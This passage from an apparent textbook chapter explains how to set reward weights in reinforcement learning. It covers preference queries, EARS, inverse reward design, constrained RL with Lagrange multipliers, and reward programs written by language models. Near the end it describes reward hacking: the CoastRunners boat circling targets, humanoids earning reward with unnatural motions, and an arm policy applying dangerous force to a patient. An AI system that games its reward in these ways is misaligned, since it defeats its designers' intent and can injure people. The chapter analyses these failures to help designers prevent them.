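Shi and Knox fit the weights by elimination. Suppose the person compares 1,000 lobby deliveries, which take 40,000 steps and injure one person, with 1,000 basement deliveries, which take 90,000 steps and injure nobody. If the person chooses the basement, then P > 50,000c, where P is the penalty per injury and c is the penalty per step. All weight vectors that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the algorithm discards the rest. The vectors that remain after all the person's answers form the feasible region.

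The next question should cut this region near its centre, so that either answer removes a large part of it. Shi and Knox consider two definitions of the centre. The analytic centre maximises the product of the distances to the region's boundaries. The volumetric centre takes more account of the region's volume, so each answer removes more of it. Shi and Knox expect the analytic centre to be good enough for most rewards, which have few features, and recommend the volumetric centre when answers are very hard to obtain.

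To narrow the range for the robot's injury penalty, a sensible next step is to ask whether the person would accept a risk of one injury in about 32,000 trips. This risk corresponds to a penalty of about 158,000, the geometric mean of 5,000 and 5,000,000. If the person accepts the risk, the penalty is below 158,000, and otherwise it is above. Four such questions narrow the range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 1.5.

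With n features, either centre needs a number of questions proportional to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate in the weights. When the weights are very unequal, ε must be small. If an injury weight of 1 represents a penalty of 5,000,000, the step weight is only 0.00000002, so an error of 0.01 would be far larger than the weight itself. For five features and R = 1, reducing ε from 0.01 to a billionth raises n log₂(n/ε) from about 45 to 161. This increase is modest for ten million times the precision, but one person would still have to answer a lot of questions.

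The questions can use hypothetical outcomes instead of recorded trips. Shi and Knox construct pairs of outcomes with the required difference. They can round the numbers or shift both outcomes towards something more familiar while preserving the comparison.

Every question splits the feasible region, so either answer is always consistent with the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If a person whose true penalty is 1,000,000 carelessly accepts the risk of one in 32,000, the algorithm discards every penalty above 158,000, and all later questions concern penalties that are too small. A designer could catch such errors by asking some earlier questions again in different words.

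#### Imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use made-up trajectories, in a method called EARS, and report experimental results. In the first of the method's two stages, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The models discuss what matters in the task, drop objectives that can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write a short program for each remaining feature. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over an episode.

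In the second stage, EARS draws random totals from those ranges to create imagined trajectories. For a pandemic, one trajectory might have few critical cases and a long, strict lockdown, and another might have more cases and looser rules. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, so the person or model comparing them has to judge only one trade-off. From many candidate pairs, EARS picks the one on which plausible reward functions disagree most, asks for a preference, and repeats. Finally, it fits a linear reward. It never runs the real environment or a simulator.

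The researchers tested EARS on three tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two ground-truth rewards for EARS to recover. To score a learned reward, they ranked 500 simulated trajectories by the learned reward and by the ground truth, then compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

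In the most practical test, a language model judged the pairs using a written description of the objectives. The alternative was to give a language model the same description and ask it to write the reward directly. One set of descriptions imitated what a careful stakeholder might write, and the other was more detailed and included the trade-offs. These are the scores for five of the six ground-truth rewards:

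| Ground-truth reward | Stakeholder description: prompting → EARS | Detailed description: prompting → EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: health, strictness, stability | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| Insulin: health | 0.27 → 0.85 | 0.21 → 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, spacing, comfort | 0.27 → about 0 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

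The sixth reward adds a political penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low. Prompting failed to produce a reward well aligned with it, even from the detailed description. EARS reached 0.73 with 2,000 preferences simulated from the ground truth.

EARS helped most with health in the insulin task, where several aims compete. It did worse than prompting on the first traffic reward with the stakeholder description, and slightly worse on the second with the detailed description. That second reward is the average speed of all vehicles, which one sentence can describe completely. Simulated preferences didn't always help either. With them, EARS scored 0.71 for the cost of insulin treatment and 0.90 for traffic speed, below prompting with either description.

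When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw observations as features, the two insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Without that stage, the pairs with the most disagreement often differed in variables unrelated to the objectives.

No people judged any pairs, so it is unknown whether a doctor could make sense of an imagined patient whose readings may be physically impossible. The score is also a weak test of how the reward treats rare disasters. If five of the 500 trajectories ended in a death, only 2% of all pairs would compare a death with a survival. A reward that got all of those pairs wrong and all the others right would still score 0.96.

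### Hand-set weights as evidence

An agent can also learn from the weights a designer sets by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt instead of grass. Its designer chooses weights that work well on a training map with only those two types of ground. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes the reward as written, it drives straight through, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

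Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in training. Let w̃ be the written weights, w the true ones and μ̃ the expected feature counts of an agent that optimises w̃ on the training map. The probability of writing w̃ is then proportional to exp(β w · μ̃), where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · μ̃)/Z(w)

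P(w) is the agent's prior, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever weights the designer writes. The lava weight therefore cancels out, and the agent stays as uncertain about it as before. But the agent does learn a lot about the weights for dirt and grass.

The exact calculation is usually too hard, because Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every alternative. In one approximation, the agent trains on the written weights, treats its own behaviour on the training map as β demonstrations, and then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

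An agent that maximises its average reward over uncertain weights uses only the average weights, so the uncertainty does not make it careful. To make it cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample several plausible weight vectors and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across them. If the delivery robot has never seen wet paint, and its sampled weights for driving through it range from −20 to +20, it plans as if the weight were −20. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, it will accept a detour of almost 200 steps to avoid the paint.

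Worst-case planning needs a reference point for measuring rewards. Shifting the features so that they are all zero for one option gives that option a reward of 0 under every weight vector, and a cautious agent nearly always picks it. In preliminary tests, measuring rewards relative to the average feature counts from training worked best.

In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the test maps. Agents that used inverse reward design entered it less often than those that took the reward literally. They also did better in a version where two sensors gave matching readings in training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The method helped even when the agent had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It was less effective when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could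 label lava as a target.

However, the agent avoids anything new, including a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. They assume linear rewards and a very simple model of designers' mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the first assumption by allowing any set of candidate rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible.

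#### Repairing a hand-set reward

Another option is to keep the hand-set reward and learn only a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes one such method, preference-based reward repair. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and fits the correction to those preferences.

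Two extra terms in the loss keep the repair to the original reward small. One discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. The other applies to wrongly ranked pairs and favours lowering the rejected trajectory's reward over raising the preferred one's. This suits rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour. In the traffic task, for instance, rewarding average speed led the controlled cars to block a slip road, which stopped other cars from joining the motorway.

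On four tasks known for reward hacking, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative, including rewards learned from scratch, within the available number of preferences. After two corrections, they were well ahead on three. The preferences were simulated here too, but the result suggests that starting from a flawed set of weights can spare people many questions, because they only have to correct the parts that go wrong.

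### Many weights fit the same data

Even perfect data can leave the weights undetermined. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many different weight vectors generally lead to policies that match the demonstrator's feature counts.

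This ambiguity is harmless if the designer wants only the policy and will use it where it was trained, but it matters if the weights are reused in a different environment. The weights from round 3 above make the robot deliver through the basement, but they give no reward for delivering. In a building with an open stairwell beside the starting point, a robot trained on them would drive into the stairwell, because that ends the episode and saves steps.

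*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that different policies can have the same feature counts. A robot that takes 70 steps on half its trips and 110 on the rest has the same average as a demonstrator who always takes 90. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce such a mixture by picking one of its policies at random at the start of each episode. The robot and the demonstrator have the same average return under any reward that is linear in the features, but the robot's trip times vary more, which matters to recipients who value punctuality.

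More varied data makes it easier to infer what a person wants. *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot might conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. A second demonstration with the laptop elsewhere would rule out some of these explanations. For the delivery robot, the designer can collect demonstrations in several buildings, then use the learned weights to train a new policy in a building where no demonstrations were collected.

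### Careful people reveal little about disasters

If a demonstrator always takes the basement when going through the lobby would injure one person per 1,000 trips, their choices show that the injury penalty is above 5,000, but it could be 6,000 or 6 billion. Only a choice to accept some risk gives an upper limit, and careful people may never make such a choice in front of an observer.

Demonstrations contain little information about very small risks. A demonstrator who injures someone on one trip in 500 has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an injury. Abbeel and Ng's good driver had no collisions, but the demonstration lasted only two minutes.

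The learning method adds a problem of its own. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method that Bobu and colleagues also adopt, the demonstrator chooses trajectories with probability proportional to e^G, where G is the return. Fitting the weights then amounts to repeating the update

w ← w + α × (demonstrator's feature counts − agent's feature counts)

where α is a small step size. If the demonstrator injures nobody and the agent injures someone on one trip in ten, each update lowers the injury weight by 0.1α. Once the agent injures someone on one trip in 10,000, each update lowers it by only 0.0001α. The penalty almost stops growing when it is just large enough to make injuries rare in the training environment. This need not be anywhere near what the demonstrator thinks an injury is worth.

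The matching guarantee is also weak here because it assumes weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With a true injury penalty of 5,000,000, the injury weight takes up nearly all of that total, and a delivery is worth only 0.000002. A policy within ε = 0.01 of the demonstrator could therefore be worse by the value of 5,000 deliveries.

With direct questions about risk, such as the choice between the lobby and the basement, nobody has to demonstrate an accident. But people may struggle to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, and that difference changes the penalty by a factor of ten. In the insulin task, both ground-truth rewards subtract 10 trillion if the patient dies, and the cost-based one subtracts 0.32 per unit of insulin. Recovering the penalty for death in the cost-based reward would mean asking people whether saving one unit of insulin justifies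 a one in 31 trillion risk of death, which nobody could answer meaningfully. For such outcomes, it makes more sense to choose an acceptable risk and calculate the penalty from it, and to learn the weights for everyday trade-offs from people.

### Errors in the model of human choice

All these methods need an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm can fit the data well and still get the weights wrong.

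The Bradley–Terry model has a known problem with short clips. Suppose someone compares two ten-step clips of the delivery robot, one heading for the door and the other heading away from it. Both clips have a return of −1, so the model predicts an even split, but nearly everyone will prefer the first. To fit that preference, the algorithm has to give extra reward for approaching the door. The designer therefore gets a shaping reward instead of the intended measure of outcomes, and it lacks the guarantee of the potential-based form.

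Earlier work cited in the paper on reward repair found that people's judgements of such clips fit regret better than return. Regret measures how much worse the agent's choices were than the best available ones. Heading away from the door has high regret, so a model based on regret predicts the preference without changing the reward. Another remedy is to show complete trajectories, as the reward-repair method does. In a deterministic environment, two complete trajectories from the same starting point differ in regret by the same amount as in return.

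Return and regret can again disagree because of chance. A robot that races through a crowd and hits nobody by luck has a high return but also a high regret. If people judge only what they see, they may prefer this trip to a slow, safe one, and their answers will lower the learned injury penalty. Describing both the risk and the result to them, as in the lobby question, makes this misreading less likely.

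Learning from demonstrations depends on similar assumptions. The maximum entropy model treats departures from the best trajectory as random, so it can fit a consistent habit as if it were a preference. If a demonstrator who dislikes lifts always avoids them, the robot will learn to use the stairwell side of the building, whatever the recipient wants.

### Features that nobody included

When a feature is missing, the algorithm can only fit people's choices using the features it has. Suppose a person keeps steering the robot away from the cobbled yard and onto a smoother, longer route because parcels break in the yard. If the features record only the difference in length, the algorithm will learn a positive weight on trip length, as if the person liked long trips.

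Learning the reward directly from raw observations removes the need to choose features, but Bobu and colleagues argue that it requires a large and varied set of demonstrations, because many reward functions fit a small set. They propose teaching the missing feature separately.

The robot first has to detect that it is missing a feature. When a person pushes the arm off its planned path, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something those features don't capture, so the robot asks for help instead of adjusting its existing weights.

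The person then provides feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they move the arm from a position above the laptop to one well clear of it, so that the feature steadily decreases. A neural network learns to give earlier positions higher values, using the Bradley–Terry formula with positions in place of trajectories. An average trace in the reward-learning experiments had 31 positions, which make 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide thousands of comparisons.

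Bobu and colleagues tested a method that learns a missing feature before learning the reward, using a robot arm in three tasks that each had one feature missing. The baseline had the same known features and learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. Learning the missing feature first gave rewards closer to the true one, regardless of how much data the two methods received, and produced better movements.

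They also asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator, using a mouse to move the arm. These features were much closer in quality to expert-taught features than to untrained ones. Even with them, the method recovered the reward better than the baseline, which had expert demonstrations from the real arm. The advantage was less clear when the robot started with no features and novices had to teach every one.

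More complicated features were harder to teach. The network learned only the general shape of a feature that penalised passing above or between two objects. It also struggled when given both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained each feature on one or the other.

Feature traces suit properties that a person can show by moving the robot's arm. "Contents broken" is harder because the robot can't sense the damage, which may go unnoticed until the recipient opens the box. The designer would have to add a sensor or find a measurable cause, such as jolts, before any of these methods could learn a weight for it.

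## Letting an optimiser set the weights

Designers may know how many injuries they would accept, but turning that number into a penalty requires knowing which routes the robot can take and how dangerous each one is. An optimiser can work out the penalty during training. It can also search for all the weights at once, or a language model can rewrite the whole reward function. Each approach still needs something from the designer:

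| Approach | The designer supplies | The optimiser sets |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Task reward, a measure of harm, a limit | The penalty for harm |
| Outer score | Features, a score for trained policies | The weights |
| Language model that writes rewards | Task description, simulator code, usually a score | Features and weights |

### Stating a limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from the task reward. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π without any injury penalty, and J_C(π) its expected number of injuries per episode. The designer chooses a limit d and asks for the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. The usual method combines the two in a formula known as the Lagrangian:

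L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the constraint multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the policy that maximises L is simply the best one for a reward with an injury weight of −λ. The algorithm trains the policy to increase L and, more slowly, updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the robot injures too many people and falls while it injures fewer than the limit allows.

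Suppose the lobby route injures someone on one trip in 200 and the basement route injures nobody. Without an injury penalty, the lobby route returns 6 and the basement route returns 1. The limit d is 0.001, or one injury in 1,000 trips, and η is 60,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the robot switches to the better route as soon as λ changes.

| Update | λ | Lobby, 6 − 0.005λ | Route chosen (basement = 1) | Change in λ |
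|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | Lobby | +240 |
| 2 | 240 | 4.8 | Lobby | +240 |
| 3 | 480 | 3.6 | Lobby | +240 |
| 4 | 720 | 2.4 | Lobby | +240 |
| 5 | 960 | 1.2 | Lobby | +240 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | Basement | −60 |
| 7 | 1,140 | 0.3 | Basement | −60 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 0.6 | Basement | −60 |
| 9 | 1,020 | 0.9 | Basement | −60 |
| 10 | 960 | 1.2 | Lobby | +240 |

From update 5 the pattern repeats, with one lobby policy for every four basement policies. The average injury rate across these policies is one in 1,000 trips, exactly the limit. But if training stops at update 10, the designer gets a robot that injures five times as many people as the limit allows.

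The best solution is to take the lobby on a random fifth of trips, for a return of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. No fixed injury penalty leads to this policy. With a penalty below 1,000 the robot always takes the lobby, above 1,000 it always takes the basement, and at exactly 1,000 every mixture of the two is equally good.

Training software often rescales the combined learning signal. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the SafePO library of safe learning algorithms, describes dividing the signal by 1 + λ so that a growing multiplier λ doesn't make the policy updates larger. When the multiplier is near 1,000, this makes the delivery reward tiny, just as dividing every weight by 1,000 does.

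#### A task that no fixed weights solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same difficulty with an agent that patrols three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of places 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible at place 0. From place 0 it must move to 1 or 2, and from either it can stay or return to 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every move spends a third of its time at each place, which solves the task.

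Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at place 0, λ₁ at place 1 and λ₂ at place 2:

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, it returns to place 0 as often as it can. That takes up half its time and leaves too little for the other two.
- If either is above 1, it stays for ever at the place with the larger weight.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so nothing steers the agent towards the right one.

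Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent sees many different values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns the best policy for each. After training, the update rule keeps running, so each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind at the corresponding place, and the agent switches policy when the shortfall grows. They prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, provided some policy can meet the requirements with some margin. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs succeeded.

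Under this scheme, each safe trip through the basement would lower the multiplier, until the delivery robot went back to the lobby and used up its allowance of injuries. The robot earns no extra reward for staying below a limit. That may be fine for noise or battery wear, but most people would want fewer injuries even when the limit permits more. The designer can keep a hand-set injury penalty in the task reward and let the multiplier add to it only when the limit would otherwise be exceeded.

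#### The price behind a limit

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. In the example, the penalty is about 1,000 per injury, because loosening the limit from one to two injuries per 1,000 trips would let the robot use the lobby on 40% of trips and raise its best return from 2 to 3. That is a gain of 1 for 0.001 more injuries per trip.

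The designer should check the multiplier after training, because it sets a trade-off they never chose directly. Here the robot gives up 10,000 steps for each injury it avoids. If the lobby became busier and the robot injured someone on one trip in 50, the multiplier would settle near 5/0.02 = 250, so each injury would count for less as the lobby became more dangerous. A limit holds the injury rate constant by changing the weight on injuries, whereas a fixed penalty lets the injury rate change with the building.

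A limit on the average cost also does little to limit the cost of the worst episodes. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car had to reach a goal safely. With an ordinary multiplier, the average cost was about 17 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 51. The paper's own method had an average cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes, with a similar task score. Methods of this kind track the remaining safety allowance in the state. The reward then drops to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded that allowance, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains.

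#### Oscillation and violations during training

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it stays high for a while after the policy has become safe. In practice, policies also take time to respond to the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the patrolling agent with gradual policy updates, the multiplier kept climbing for about 8,000 iterations after it had passed the threshold before the agent switched behaviour.

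*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found that costs oscillated or were slow to recover from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. It proposed using a PID controller, a method from control engineering, which adds to the running total a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing.

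Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how much of training agents spent above the limit when each type of multiplier was combined with four learning algorithms on two tasks. Agents exceeded the limit for 55–81% of training with ordinary multipliers, 45–73% with PID multipliers, and 29–71% with the paper's own controller, which also estimates and cancels disturbances. This controller starts with a limit close to the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it. In one test, removing the gradual tightening raised the share from 33% to 65%, so much of the improvement may come from giving an unskilled agent a looser limit.

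These figures describe training, which matters most for a robot that learns among real people. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the end of training instead. They carried out 2,480 runs on eight tasks, with two cost limits for each task. For the fixed penalties, they swept 25 values and picked the one that seemed to suit each limit. Counting their results over the 16 combinations of task and limit gives:

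| Penalty | Best of those within the limit | Average final cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 7 | 4 |
| PID multiplier | 6 | 7 |

On one combination, all three ended above the limit. The ordinary multiplier exceeded it by at most 11%, while the PID version once ended at 27 when the limit was 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, without the term for the rate of change, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier gains, but it shows that a more elaborate controller can do worse if nobody tunes it for the task.

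Results also varied between runs, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual policies that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Doing so seems sensible, along with a separate safety test of the specific policy that will be used.

Rare harms need special care because each update to the multiplier depends on measured injuries. Suppose the limit is one injury in 100,000 trips and the multiplier changes after every 1,000 trips. Even a robot that injures people at ten times the permitted rate will show no injuries in about 90% of these batches. The multiplier will usually drift down and then jump after an accident, since one injury in a batch is 100 times the permitted rate. Averaging over many batches reduces the jumps but makes the multiplier respond even later.

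Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty can be high in the lobby and low elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillations worse. The paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the multipliers have adjusted.

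### Searching with an outer score

Instead of stating limits, a designer can train a policy on each of many candidate rewards and score the resulting policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this idea to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges the result. If A(R) is the policy that a learning procedure produces with reward R, and F is the fitness score, the best reward is the one that maximises

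E[F(A(R))]

where the average is over chance in training and testing. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively. Each candidate reward gave a value to every combination of a few facts, such as whether the agent was hungry or thirsty. They trained an agent on each and kept the reward whose agent collected the most fitness over its lifetime.

They argued that the best reward need not be the fitness itself. The reward only has to produce a good policy with a particular learning algorithm in the time available, so a reward that includes helpful hints can work better than one that states the goal exactly.

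Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. The robot's five weights involve four free choices, so trying ten values for each would take 10,000 training runs. Choosing the score is a more basic difficulty. If it counts only deliveries per day, removing an injury penalty that slows the robot down can raise the score. If it subtracts 1,000 for each injury, the designer is still setting the injury weight by hand.

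The search can also select a policy that looks safe only because it was lucky in testing. Suppose 100 candidate policies each injure someone on one trip in 1,000 on average, and the designer tests each for 1,000 trips. About 37 of them will finish without an injury. The designer therefore needs to test the winning policy again on new trips, and for much longer.

#### Evolved weights in Quake III

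Competitive games avoid the first of these difficulties, because winning is a simple score that covers everything the designer wants. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag, and the one with more captures after five minutes wins.

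The researchers trained 30 agents at once, playing with and against each other. Each agent had its own weights for events that earn points in the game, such as capturing a flag, and learned to maximise the weighted sum. A slower process replaced agents that had a low chance of winning with copies of stronger ones, and changed the copies' event weights and training settings, so the weights could adapt as the agents improved.

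An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The best comparison agent with hand-tuned event rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players. The agents with evolved weights became much better than those players. Two professional game testers practised for 12 hours against one pair of these agents and still won just a quarter of the games.

The winning agents also had a different network design, a memory and a varied set of training partners, so their success cannot be attributed to the evolved weights alone. Still, the experiment shows that people can let a search choose the event weights when they have a reliable final score and enough computing power to train a whole population.

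#### Correcting a designer's hints

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use an outer score to decide how far an agent should trust its designer's hints. The designer writes a primary reward r_p, which measures success, and an auxiliary reward r_aux, which contains the hints. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

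and adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to produce a policy with a high primary return. It also favours rewards that work with a small discount factor, since these have to guide the agent step by step.

BARFI calculates which way to move the weights, which avoids testing many settings separately. When training has converged, the policy's average update is zero. A small change in the weights makes it nonzero, and the policy has to shift to bring it back to zero. Multiplying that shift by the rate at which the primary return changes with the policy shows whether the change in weights would increase that return.

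The researchers compared BARFI with adding the hints to the primary reward. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and the misleading hints rewarded the actions of a bad policy. In MountainCar, a score near 1 is best, and the poor hint rewarded high speed.

| Task and hints | Hints simply added | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good hints | 499 | 487 |
| CartPole, misleading hints | 9 | 476 |
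| MountainCar, good hints | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, reward for speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In CartPole, BARFI did slightly worse than simply adding the designer's hints to the reward when the hints were good, and far better when they were misleading. In a grid world, the designer gave +100 for reaching the goal and +50 for entering the central square, which encouraged the agent to keep circling through the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering that square.

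The paper also reports scores of 9 and 0 for potential-based shaping with good hints, but these aren't evidence against the original method. The hints depended on the agent's actions, while the theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. With a bonus of 1 for each good action and a discount factor of 0.99, two good actions in a row earn a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the altered formula penalises behaviour the designer wanted to encourage.

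BARFI protects only what is in the primary reward. In one experiment with a running robot, the auxiliary reward was a penalty for effort. When the researchers made this penalty four times as large, only BARFI still made progress, since it could adjust the penalty's influence. It could adjust the influence of an injury penalty in the same way, so anything the designer isn't willing to trade away has to go into the primary reward.

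### Language models that write reward code

Searches over weights leave the features fixed. *Eureka* (2023) has a language model write the entire reward function as a program. The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a function F that scores trained policies. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several reward programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
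3. F scores the policies, and the method keeps the reward with the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward with a summary of how its components changed during training, and writes improved versions.

In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

A success score can miss how the agent succeeds. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid kicked or threw the package there. In their own method, RDA, a model that can interpret images reviews recordings of each policy, scores it on every part of the instruction and describes what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies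 succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions better. However, another model of the same type rated how well the policies followed the instructions, so the test may miss the same errors that RDA misses.

#### What BIRD found

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under matched conditions. The researchers compared Eureka, RDA and four other published methods on simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, using eight rewards in each of five rounds, except for one method that trained fewer. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards side by side, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods performed similarly to one another.

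They also switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

Evolving separate groups of rewards, as REvolve does, had no clear benefit when added to other methods, so REvolve's good results may depend on how its parts work together. The researchers then built two new methods from simple choices, and these ranked first and second overall.

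Later rounds brought smaller improvements, which the researchers attribute to the form of the rewards. Most of the programs are weighted sums, and after the first draft the language model mainly retunes the coefficients, much as a human designer adjusts weights by trial and error.

The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks, either. Across 40 combinations of method and task in one set, the distance between the revised and supplied rewards fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. A smaller distance also did not predict a better policy. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that a good training reward need not resemble the measure of success.

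#### High scores for bad behaviour

On the harder tasks, most of the searches used the benchmark's hand-written reward as their outer score, and this reward had loopholes. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl. Nine of the policies had earned at least 75% of the reward needed to count as a success, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training or the reward was at fault, the researchers programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

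In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The designers had included terms for contact force in that reward, but these evidently did not prevent a policy with a dangerous spike in force from scoring well. A separate reward in the same benchmark, based on human preferences, gave the policy a poor score.

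Watching recordings would not reliably catch this. On simple arm tasks, human ratings of task completion agreed closely with the benchmark scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. On the patient-care tasks the correlation was only 0.36, partly because contact is hard to see on video and the force involved may not show at all. The model that judged the recordings made its largest errors on high-scoring policies, where telling good from better matters most for a search. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two raters, both involved in the research.

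An automatic judge therefore needs the force readings as well as the pictures. A designer who knows the highest safe force can also reject any candidate policy that exceeds it in testing, however well the policy scores otherwise.

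## How hand-set and learned rewards fail under optimisation

The policy that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons is an example of reward hacking, or earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. It happens when a reward function ranks a bad policy above a good one and training finds the bad one. In the best-known case, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

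### Where a wrong ranking comes from

The delivery robot has shown three causes of a wrong ranking. A designer can tell them apart by asking what would correct it.

| Cause | What would correct the ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Other weights on the same features | Injuring one person per 1,000 trips to save 20 steps |
| Missing outcome | A new feature | Taking the cobbled yard, where parcels break |
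| Measurement that can be gamed | A sensor that records what really happened | Tipping the parcel out near the door |

The remedy for one cause can make another worse. Raising the delivery weight, for example, only makes tipping out the parcel more profitable.

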